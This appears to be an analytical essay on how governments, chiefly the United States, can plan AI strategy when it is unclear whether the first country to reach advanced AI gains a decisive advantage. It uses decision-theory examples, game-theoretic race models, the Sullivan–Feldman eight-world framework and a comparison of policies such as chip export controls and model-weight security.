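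| Strategy | Decisive world | Non-decisive world | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Hedge | 45 | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| Adoption | 10 | 80 | 10 | 50 |

The sprint scores only 60 if the first mover gains a decisive advantage, because the country might still lose the race. It scores 30 otherwise, because the country would have spent heavily and alarmed its rival in pursuit of an advantage that didn't exist.

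Expected value weights each score by its probability. If the chance of the decisive world is q, the sprint is worth 30 + 30q, the hedge 70 − 25q and adoption 80 − 70q. Adoption is therefore best when q is below 22%, the hedge between 22% and 73%, and the sprint above that. The chain of four links, each with a 70% chance of holding, gave a q of 24% if the links were independent and 43% in the toy calculation where they weren't. At 24%, the hedge and adoption are almost tied, at 64 and 63. At 43%, the hedge is nine points ahead of adoption.

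Maximin needs no probabilities. It picks the option with the highest worst score, which here is the hedge, at 45. The drawback is that it ignores every score except each option's worst. If the hedge were worth 31 in both worlds, maximin would still rank it above the sprint, giving up 29 points in one world to gain one in the other. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

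Minimax regret also works without probabilities. An option's regret in a given world is the difference between its score and the best score available there. The sprint has no regret in the decisive world and a regret of 50 in the other, where adoption would have scored 80. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the hedge.

A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which strategy comes out best. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme worth 100 in the decisive world and nothing in the other. The hedge's largest regret rises to 55 while the sprint's stays at 50, so the sprint is now best. Yet the crash programme is not a serious candidate, because its own largest regret is 80.

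### Looking for the futures in which a strategy fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making at RAND for policies whose effects last for decades. They call a problem deeply uncertain if people disagree about how to value the outcomes, as well as about the probabilities or the model. A single column of scores hides disagreement about values, because one official might accept a poorer country in return for a lower risk of war when another would not.

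One method starts with hundreds to millions of plausible futures. A computer searches them for futures in which a proposed strategy does badly, people revise the strategy, and the computer searches again. The aim is to find a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of everyone involved. This is related to minimax regret, which the statistician L. J. Savage recommended for people who are vague about their probabilities.

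A small example shows how this approach differs from the other rules. Suppose the hedge is worth 20, 30 or 45 points in the decisive world and the sprint is worth 40, 50 or 60, which gives nine versions of that world. A strategy does well enough if it comes within 20 points of the best. The sprint passes in all nine versions but fails in the non-decisive world, while adoption fails in all nine and passes in the non-decisive world. The hedge passes in the non-decisive world and in six of the nine decisive versions. It fails in the other three, where the sprint is at least 30 points better. The government now knows where its hedge is weak and can try to make it worth more in those cases.

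The analyst still has to choose which futures to include and what counts as performing well enough. With a limit of 10 points instead of 20, the hedge passes in only three of the nine futures. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at the start, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one.

They use probabilities late in the analysis, to work out how far the odds would have to move before the choice changed. A government that puts the decisive world at 40% should keep the original hedge as long as the true probability is between 22% and 73%. Judging whether the odds fall within that range is easier than naming them exactly. In their test case, sustainable development over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust, so they chose one that adapts as events unfold.

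### What is a half-measure worth?

The hedge does well in the example mainly because it scores three-quarters as much as the sprint in the decisive world. Someone who thinks that second place means defeat would reject that number, so the next table changes only the hedge's score in that world.

| Hedge's score | When the hedge has the highest expected value | Best by maximin | Best by minimax regret |
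|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | q between 22% and 73% | Hedge | Hedge |
| 35 | q between 29% and 62% | Hedge | Hedge |
| 25 | q between 40% and 53% | Sprint | Hedge |
| 20 | Never the sole best | Sprint | Hedge |

At a score of 20, all three options tie when q is exactly 50%. Adoption is best when q is lower, and the sprint is best when it is higher. A government that maximises expected value should then choose one of those two, since a compromise can at best tie with them.

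The result also depends on how dangerous the sprint itself is. Suppose its dangers cut its score in the decisive world from 60 to 40. The original hedge, which scores 45 there, is then better than the sprint in both worlds, so the sprint can't be justified however likely the decisive world is. If the hedge adds no such risk, a one-in-three chance that the sprint ends in a catastrophe worth nothing would produce this cut, and any chance above one in four would put the sprint below the hedge.

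*Against racing to AGI* makes a chance of that size easier to imagine. It lists five kinds of catastrophe that racing could bring, from a takeover by misaligned AI to preventive war, and points out that they depend on quite different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the others. Five independent risks of 6% each would give a 27% chance that at least one happens. The paper gives no such figures, though, and if the extra risk from racing is closer to 5%, the sprint's score would barely change.

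People therefore disagree about what half-measures are worth as well as about the odds. Two advisers who put the chance of a decisive advantage at 30% and 70% would both choose the original hedge. Two who agree on 60% would choose differently if they valued the hedge at 45 and 20 in a world where the first mover gains that advantage. The evidence on catching up and conversion bears on both disputes. If a follower a few months behind keeps its nuclear deterrent and can soon match the leader's AI, a decisive advantage is less likely, and staying close is also worth more.

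### What odds have people published?

Published estimates of the chance of a decisive advantage are scarce. The most direct ones come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper gives an estimate for each of three dates by which AI research might become fully automated.

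| Full automation by the end of | Any country (MacAskill) | United States (Taylor) | China (Taylor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| 2035 | 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 2045 | 60% | 35% | 50% |

The totals are lower for later dates partly because MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if automation comes later. Taylor's figures also put China ahead of the United States by 2045. An American who accepted these figures would have a reason to hurry unrelated to the total.

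These estimates are personal judgements from a rough note, and Forethought acknowledges that it might have ranked the three scenarios differently on another day. The estimates also assume that AI research becomes fully automated and that AI does not take over. In the invented example, an estimate of 90% would favour the sprint. But a government can't use that figure without adding back the chance of an AI takeover, which is one of the main reasons not to sprint.

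*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a larger survey, for which the Council on Foreign Relations collected 362 responses from its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes between April and June 2026. Asked how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread by 2035, 46% leaned towards two or three actors and 54% towards dozens. Only 10% answered near the middle of the scale, so an average would reflect few respondents' views. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

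The survey is only indirect evidence, because two or three powers with frontier AI might hold each other in check. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84% lived in North America, so the survey also shows little about expectations in Beijing. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is even less direct evidence. There, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6%, but they might have given a much higher figure for a state that controlled the same AI.

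### Planning for the decisive world even if it is unlikely

A decisive first-mover advantage can be worth planning for even if it seems improbable. A state that is unprepared for one could lose its independence, while a state that prepares unnecessarily mostly loses money and influence. The loss of independence might also be permanent, since in the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely. If a lead of months were enough to be decisive, an unprepared state would have no time to correct its mistake, whereas an overprepared one could cut back at any time.

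Suppose a government counts each point in the decisive world ten times, because the consequences there would last ten times as long. The hedge then beats adoption when q is above 3%, and the sprint beats the hedge when q is above 21%, instead of 73%. Someone who thinks the decisive world is unlikely could then reasonably favour a sprint.

But the weight multiplies any difference between the options, including one that favours the hedge. If the sprint's dangers reduce its score in the decisive world to 40, the hedge is five points better there, and a tenfold weight makes that fifty. A nuclear war or a loss of control over AI would be irreversible too. High stakes therefore support a sprint only if it is the best way to survive in the decisive world.

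Very large stakes also let tiny probabilities decide the strategy. If each point in the decisive world counts a million times as much, the sprint beats the original hedge once q is above about three in a million. Almost any imaginable threat would then justify almost any policy, and an opponent could invent an equally remote disaster that only a sprint would cause. This objection works well against arguments that rely on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but it is much weaker when the chance is 10% or 20%, because people insure against smaller risks all the time.

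A similar dispute concerns how soon AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If a government began preparing in the 2020s and transformative AI did not arrive until 2050, the government would still have gained trained staff and the ability to test AI systems. Critics answer that too much caution also does harm, but that this harm is spread out and slow to appear. For instance, nobody can count the inventions that a premature regulation prevented.

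The study recommends prioritizing policies that are useful in many scenarios and stating openly which policies make sense only under one assumption. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds a second test, whether a policy offers cheap protection against the most severe futures. Better security at AI laboratories could pass both tests. A sprint to be first is neither cheap nor useful in many futures, so the case for preparing early does not extend to it.

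In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor give another reason not to plan automatically for the most urgent case. To decide where people who want AI to go well should direct their effort, they multiply the probability of each scenario by the difference the effort would make in it. Urgent scenarios are often more dangerous and more neglected, but slower ones leave time to train people, raise money and understand the problem. MacAskill and Taylor conclude that people who can start work immediately on preventing an AI takeover should probably focus on shorter timelines, and funders on somewhat longer ones. For a government, this suggests that the branches able to act within months should prepare for the fastest scenario, while those that build power plants should plan for slower ones.

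### When the plan changes the odds

In all the calculations so far, the government's choice doesn't affect q. But if a sprint speeds up AI research everywhere, it might help bring about the fast progress that makes a lead decisive.

Suppose q is 60% if the country hedges and 80% if it sprints. The hedge is then worth 55 and the sprint 54, so the hedge is slightly better. A government that expects everyone to race might mistakenly use 80% for both options, which would lower the hedge's value to 50 and make the sprint look better.

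Forecasts can have the same effect. The RAND study's example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a timetable for the whole industry because each firm feared falling behind. A widely believed forecast that the first mover will win everything could likewise persuade governments to fund a race.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a table of payoffs that allows for doubt about a decisive advantage. A state gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly right, but with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument therefore depends on the paper's next claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

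The same numbers show how large that influence has to be. If the rival has a 90% chance of responding to a race by racing too, racing is worth 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact payoffs, but the case for holding back still depends on influencing the rival. A government that thinks its rival has already decided has no reason to accept their conclusion.

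### What is waiting worth?

A government might wait to find out which world it is in before choosing a strategy. In the original example with q at 40%, the hedge is worth 60. If the government lost nothing by waiting, it could sprint in the decisive world and focus on adoption in the other. It would then average 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72, so the information is worth 12 points.

However, delay usually makes a later sprint less effective. If a late sprint scored only 30 in the decisive world, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60, the same as choosing the hedge today. Waiting is therefore a poor choice if the answer comes only when the race is half over, or if the evidence is too weak to change anyone's mind.

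Information also has no value if nobody acts on it. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A government that says it is waiting for evidence should be able to say what evidence would make it act.

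Governments can act while they wait. RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023) recommends "sequential robustness", in which governments use the solutions they already have, work on problems that lack one, and keep studying new threats, on the assumption that the uncertainty will persist. A hedge can work in this way. Part of its 45 points in the decisive world would come from being able to speed up later, which requires chips and researchers.

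### Can a race destroy the value of waiting?

Economists call the freedom to delay an investment a real option. If an investment is expensive and irreversible, and its results are very uncertain, a company often does better by waiting. Competition weakens this reason for waiting, because a rival may take the market first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that in a winner-takes-all race to AGI, the value of waiting practically disappears.

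The model has a leader, which deploys AGI, and a follower, which doesn't. V is the value of AGI, and p is the chance that it works as intended. If it does not, each state loses D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower receives a share S of the prize. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

follower: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if

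V > I / ((1 − 2S) × p).

If p is 0.8, D is 200, I is 10 and S is zero because the winner takes everything, leading is better than following whenever V is above 12.5. But the leader only breaks even when V reaches 62.5. If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each state rushes to deploy a technology that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 400 leaves the lower threshold unchanged and raises the upper one to 112.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

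A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance, deploying first reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Each state can believe that its own AI is the safer one, so both may have this reason to hurry.

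Tan's argument is correct on its assumptions, but it assumes that the first mover gains a decisive advantage, which is the point in dispute. A shorter version published by the Lowy Institute also starts from a "massive first-mover advantage". If the follower gets a share of the prize, the pressure to race falls. Suppose the follower gets nothing if the advantage is decisive and 45% of the prize if it isn't. With a 50% chance of a decisive advantage, the follower's average share is 22.5%, and leading is better only when V is above about 23. With a 20% chance, V must be above about 45. Doubt about a decisive advantage therefore makes waiting more attractive, even if the states sign no agreement. With these numbers, the follower would need about 44% of the prize to close the suicide region completely.

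The model also leaves out the possibility that both states wait. It compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way. Suppose instead that both continued safety research until p reached 0.95, and that each then had an even chance of leading. With V at 50, the leader would gain 27.5 and the follower would lose 10, an average gain of 8.75 for each, whereas today's leader expects to lose 10. Waiting still has value in this version, but only if both states wait.

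Tan acknowledges that the model doesn't include the value of the option to wait and leaves that for later work. Tan also expects that a warning shot, meaning a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D, which cancels out. But a disaster might also convince both states that their own AI was less likely to work as intended. If p fell from 0.8 to 0.4, leading would be better only when V was above 25 instead of 12.5, so a warning shot could delay deployment somewhat.

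### Can a state be confident of winning?

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can have good reason to be confident of winning. He thinks the uncertainty is inherent in the competition and that neither intelligence nor money can remove it. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do. New methods keep upsetting predictions based on computing power, and automated research will add more surprises. Militaries have often misjudged how new weapons would perform in war.

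States also know little about each other. In 2023 the United States discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Similarly, a government that thinks its AI project is secure may already have lost its secrets. Agencies also keep secrets from each other, so a leader's advisers may not know everything their own government knows.

Doubt about winning is not enough reason to avoid a race, since a sprint with a modest chance of success can still have the highest expected value if the prize is big enough. Drexler's second point matters more. If one side became confident of winning, the other would see that it was losing and might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones, so growing confidence could make the leader less safe.

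In the invented example, the sprint becomes attractive only when a decisive advantage is likely, which is also when a rival has the most to fear. At a q of 80%, the sprint is worth 54 and the hedge 50, a small margin. The hedge would be worth more if sprinting added more than about a 7% chance that the rival's response would leave the country with nothing. Only the added risk counts, because the rival might respond to a hedge too.

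Drexler recommends steps that have little downside whoever turns out to be ahead, such as joint work on verification and on defensive uses of AI. States could keep competing and make a "late pivot" to mostly cooperative security once the dangers and benefits are clearer. Drexler thinks such a plan is possible because the long run is easier to predict than the next year. Very capable AI should eventually make software secure, let states check each other's weapons without exposing every secret, and produce defensive equipment in huge quantities, roughly in that order.

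Pivoting late means waiting, which is worth little if the decisive moment comes before the pivot. Drexler puts mass production of defensive weapons last, and a state might gain a dangerous offensive capability well before then. The early steps also have more drawbacks than Drexler suggests, since a rival can learn something useful from a verification system. They are still far less risky than a sprint, and a government that took them could change its mind later.

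## What would a national strategy for both possibilities contain?

A government that wants to be able to change its mind still has to pass budgets, write export rules and decide what to keep secret. The United States is the most important case because it leads in AI. Its leaders talk as if the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, but its policies are more mixed.

### What American policy assumes

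In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project for AGI. Its proposal makes sense mainly if reaching AGI first brings something that a runner-up cannot get.

President Trump adopted a similar goal but left the work to private companies. In January 2025 he signed an order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulations that hold back American AI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the administration likened to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up science with AI (Priyadarshini, *Trump Launches “Genesis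 Mission” to Fast-Track America’s AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, 2025).

Other policies fit a world in which leads are brief. Another July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aims to get other countries to adopt American AI and standards. Winning customers abroad matters most when rivals will soon have similar products. A June 2026 order emphasised light regulation, closer work with industry and better cyber defences, according to w.media's *Trump’s Executive Order frames U.S. AI policy around deregulation* (2026).

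On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new name is unhelpful for planning because, if it covers every chatbot, officials will need another term for the system that would change their plans. Foreign governments may also find it harder to tell whether an American claim of super intelligence is a boast or describes a real breakthrough.

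In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The same rule abolished the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government would probably have kept that classification and taken more control over the leading companies if it were convinced that a lead of months would decide the contest, but it would not have put so much effort into chips if it were convinced that leads never last. American policy reflects both assumptions, and it would be easier to judge if officials said which assumption each measure depends on.

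### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, have proposed a way to make such assumptions explicit in their Foreign Affairs article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, with systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate what others discover? Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

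| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that nobody else shares |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to build defences |
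| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Keep up a long contest in innovation |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied AI the usual choice abroad |

Worlds One and Seven make a useful pair. China races in both, so any difference in the best strategy comes from the technology.

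In World One, the first state to build superintelligence could gain lasting economic and military advantages, and in the extreme case nobody could ever catch up. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might then have to consider a new Manhattan Project, perhaps using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The United States would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also seek an understanding with China about the danger of losing control of AI. If the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from doing the same, and it would need another plan in case China built it first.

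In World Seven, AI is powerful but limited, and competitors soon copy every breakthrough, so investors may put too little money into research. The United States would still have to keep pace, since falling behind could leave its networks and armed forces vulnerable, but the larger contest would be over whose systems the rest of the world uses. Sullivan and Feldman would have the government help finance data centres and networks abroad. Secrecy would achieve little, so American companies might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of their models.

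### From a map to a plan

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each policy makes sense there. Officials should then ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, above all World One, even if those worlds are less likely. They should favour policies that work in several worlds or that a later government could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the answers to the three questions are changing, and the government would keep a plan ready for each world.

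A base case can be the most likely world and still be less likely than not. Suppose an official is 70% sure that AI will level off, 70% sure that catching up is easy and 70% sure that China is racing. If these answers are independent, World Seven has a probability of only 34%, and World One has 6%. But superintelligence could make catching up harder. If catching up is hard in 60% of the futures with superintelligence, instead of 30%, the chance of World One doubles to about 13%. The official's base case hasn't changed, but ignoring World One is now much riskier.

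American policy can also move the country from one world to another. Export controls can make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman also expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two might turn into World One just when the United States was relying on having no rival.

The framework has no separate question about whether a lead in AI would convert into dominance. Sullivan and Feldman write that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive. But a leader in World One might still be unable to disarm a rival with submarines and mobile missiles. In World One, the leader could therefore become dominant, or it could become very rich but remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. A Manhattan Project is much easier to justify in the first case.

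Once superintelligence is clearly within reach, Sullivan and Feldman suggest replacing the first question with whether superintelligence will be beneficial or dangerous. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is a reason to add that question early, because safety measures take time to develop.

### Preparing without a forecast

The AGI Rideout strategy depends less on guessing correctly whether the first mover will gain a decisive advantage. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the Cold War rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy's priorities are to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible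 afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the proposal in more detail and criticises it. Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch rivals. They would also spread out infrastructure and build in spare capacity. The reviewer objects that if AI improves itself fast enough, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. This objection is fair for a country that has fallen far behind, but weaker for the United States, whose companies would keep advancing under Rideout and whose nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

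The review also finds a contradiction between Frelinger and Mueller's doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI and their expectation that a new intelligence centre will spot dangerous uses of AI in time. But a new weapon is often easier to recognise than progress towards AGI inside a laboratory, because armies test and practise with it. However, a government that waits to see the weapon has less time to respond.

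Brian Jackson of RAND makes a more commercial argument for resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) distinguishes five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to lead the world's AI market, to use AI in the military, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that the benefits of reaching AGI first arrive over many years, not immediately, and are reduced by the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The country with the largest net benefit over time wins, whether or not it reached AGI first.

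Jackson expects accidents to be common because companies are connecting AI agents to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. In a 2026 survey of companies that already use AI, the consulting firm Deloitte found that almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents. Only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

Resilience could outweigh an early start. Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 100 units of benefit a year from it, but the leader loses 40 of them to accidents and the better-prepared follower loses only 20. Eight years after the leader gets advanced AI, both have a net total of 480, and the follower then moves ahead. If the follower loses 35 a year instead of 20, it doesn't catch up until year 26.

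These figures assume a constant yearly benefit. If the benefit grows by 20% a year as the technology improves, and the follower stays two years behind the leader, the follower's yearly net benefit is about 93% of the leader's and the follower never catches up. With the larger difference in accident losses, resilience can overcome the two-year delay only if growth is below about 15% a year. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if progress is steady and weakest in an intelligence explosion, although resilience would reduce the damage in both.

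People who disagree about racing may still agree on some basic conditions. The RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) names two that humanity must meet to benefit from AI. Humans must keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside AI, and relations between competing states must be stable enough to make this possible. A Fudan University centre published a Chinese version, and Yuan (2026), introducing it, highlights a shared US and Chinese interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

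That is a good reason for both countries to avoid irreversible steps. But it won't settle a budget dispute, because someone who wants to develop AI as fast as possible can say that losing to China would end American self-determination, and an opponent can say the same about losing control of AI.

### Six policies in two worlds

The table compares six policies in World One, where first place may be decisive, and World Seven, where it probably isn't. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and some could change with the details of a policy.

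| Policy | Benefit in World One | Benefit in World Seven | Cost if the assumption is wrong | Can a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Large: slow a racing rival | Small: buy some time | Strict controls lose sales in World Seven; loose ones strengthen a rival in World One | Rules, yes; chips already sold, no |
| Securing model weights | Very large: prevent theft of the lead | Moderate: keep out criminals and slow copying | Slower research and less sharing in World Seven | Mostly, but a stolen model is gone for good |
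| Centralised national project | Possibly large: pool chips and secrets | Small: rivals soon copy the results | Less competition, wasted money and an alarmed rival | With great difficulty |
| Wide adoption | Moderate: income and practical experience | Very large: the main source of advantage | More exposure to unsafe AI in World One | Partly, until organisations depend on it |
| Exports to allies | Moderate: shared costs and stronger controls | Very large: American systems spread first | Chips or secrets may leak in World One | Future sales, yes; past ones, hardly |
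| Resilience to AI-enabled attacks | Large: less damage and more time to respond | Large: AI keeps more of its benefits | Some wasted money and slower deployment | Mostly |

The chip export rule of November 2026 shows how these costs arise. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a certain amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is enough for ordinary business use but not for training a frontier model. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence now, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United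 States.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. A safer lead would be worth far more than that in World One, but in World Seven a good part of that business might go to Chinese suppliers.

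If catching up is easy, the usefulness of the controls depends on why it is easy. Sullivan and Feldman point out that the controls are nearly useless if China makes good chips of its own, but still slow it down if it relies on theft or distillation. The controls may also encourage China to build the chip industry that would make them useless. A government can relax the controls quickly but cannot take back chips that companies have already sold, which is a reason to loosen slowly when in doubt.

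The Biden administration issued worldwide chip rules in January 2025, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce them, and the Commerce Department formally withdrew most of them 18 months later. Each change was reversible, but a foreign customer who has seen all three may prefer a supplier whose government is more predictable.

**Securing model weights.** The classification that the Commerce Department abolished applied to the legal export of certain weights. It would not have stopped a thief, so its loss matters less than the companies' own security. Cheaper measures that stop criminals may not stop the intelligence service of a major power. They might be enough in World Seven, but in World One they would leave the lead open to theft. Better measures could take years to put in place, so a cautious government would start on them early.

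**A centralised national project.** Even in World One, Sullivan and Feldman see a trade-off, because one organisation is easier to guard but several competing laboratories may find the answer faster. In World Seven, others would soon copy whatever a single national champion built. Closing the project would not bring back the companies it had absorbed, and a rival that had started its own project in response might not stop. A government can prepare without building anything by drafting the legal powers, choosing sites and agreeing with companies in advance how an emergency programme would work. These preparations would cost little, but they would not remove the delay between deciding to start and having the chips in one place.

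**Wide adoption.** RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes AI competition as a marathon in which countries spread the technology through their economies, and calls the sprint to AGI the wrong race. Adoption also has some value in World One, because it brings in money for chips and shows where systems fail. But organisations may lay off the people who used to do the work. If an AI system then proves unsafe, they can't switch it off without stopping the work too.

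**Exports to allies.** Export controls depend on allies, who make much of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips and will cooperate more willingly if they get access to American AI in return. In World One, this access would have to be selective, with strict security at every data centre, but in World Seven such conditions would slow the spread of American systems. Letting customers use a model without giving them its weights would work tolerably in both worlds, and the United States could end the arrangement later.

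**Resilience to AI-enabled attacks.** *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends strengthening critical infrastructure and bringing more AI experts into government. Players in RAND's exercise about a rogue AI chose similar priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared before a crisis. CNAS (2025) adds regular exercises with companies and reviews after each incident.

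Project Glasswing found software flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them, so paying people to repair and update important software may now be worth more than paying for another search. The repairs would be useful whether the attacker was a superintelligence or an amateur with a downloaded model. They would not stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage by other means, such as finding missile submarines, so resilience also has to include protecting the nuclear deterrent.

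### Where the policies conflict

A secret national project is the clearest case where preparing for one possibility conflicts with preparing for the other. Secrecy protects the lead, but a rival that can't see what the project is for may assume the worst and try to sabotage it. Secrecy would also make it harder for the United States to show that it was keeping an agreement, and the project would take chips and engineers away from companies spreading AI through the economy. A government could reduce the alarm by being open about the project's size, purpose and safety rules while hiding the model weights and methods, but this would reassure a rival only if it could tolerate the stated purpose.

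Protecting weights conflicts with spreading American AI abroad, since publishing a model's weights is one of the quickest ways to win foreign users. American companies could publish older or weaker models and keep the best ones closed. But if progress speeds up, a year-old model may be too far behind to attract users, while a recent one may be too dangerous to publish.

The November chip rule is in tension with another US export policy, which is to get the world to use American AI. Companies in five large markets must now get a licence for the chips. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, which helps American cloud companies build in those markets instead. That may suit the US government, but it gives governments that want locally owned AI infrastructure a new reason to look to China.

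Adopting AI can also reduce resilience. Every AI agent that a hospital or power company installs is another system that may fail or be attacked. Jackson's net benefit is a sensible test. An AI system that saves $10 million a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $300 million accident loses $5 million a year on average. Controls that cost $2 million a year and cut that chance to 1% would slow the introduction of AI slightly, but the same system would then gain $5 million a year on average.

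Heavily protected data centres may alarm a rival, so a government could begin its resilience programme by repairing civilian software and stocking spare parts for the power grid. These measures are harder to mistake for preparations to attack.

### Does a hedge decide anything?

A strategy for every possibility can become an excuse to give each agency some money and make no hard choices. Sullivan and Feldman are open to this criticism because they don't name a base case, and officials with opposite beliefs could each use their framework to justify what they were already doing. Keeping eight plans ready would also take many skilled people.

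Spreading money thinly can be worse than betting on one outcome. Suppose a government has a budget of 60 and six programmes that each need 20 to work. If it splits the money equally, none of them will work, but it could fully fund three instead. Security against foreign intelligence services is probably a programme of this kind, since a thief needs only one way in.

A serious hedge therefore has to leave some things out. On the evidence in the table, the United States should fully fund resilience and the security of model weights, because both are valuable whether or not the first mover gains a decisive advantage. It should promote adoption and exports under conditions it can tighten later, and keep chip controls where they clearly slow frontier training. It should plan for a national project but not start one. This plan seems to make real choices, since supporters of a sprint would dislike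 the decision not to start a national project and supporters of an open global market would dislike the chip controls.

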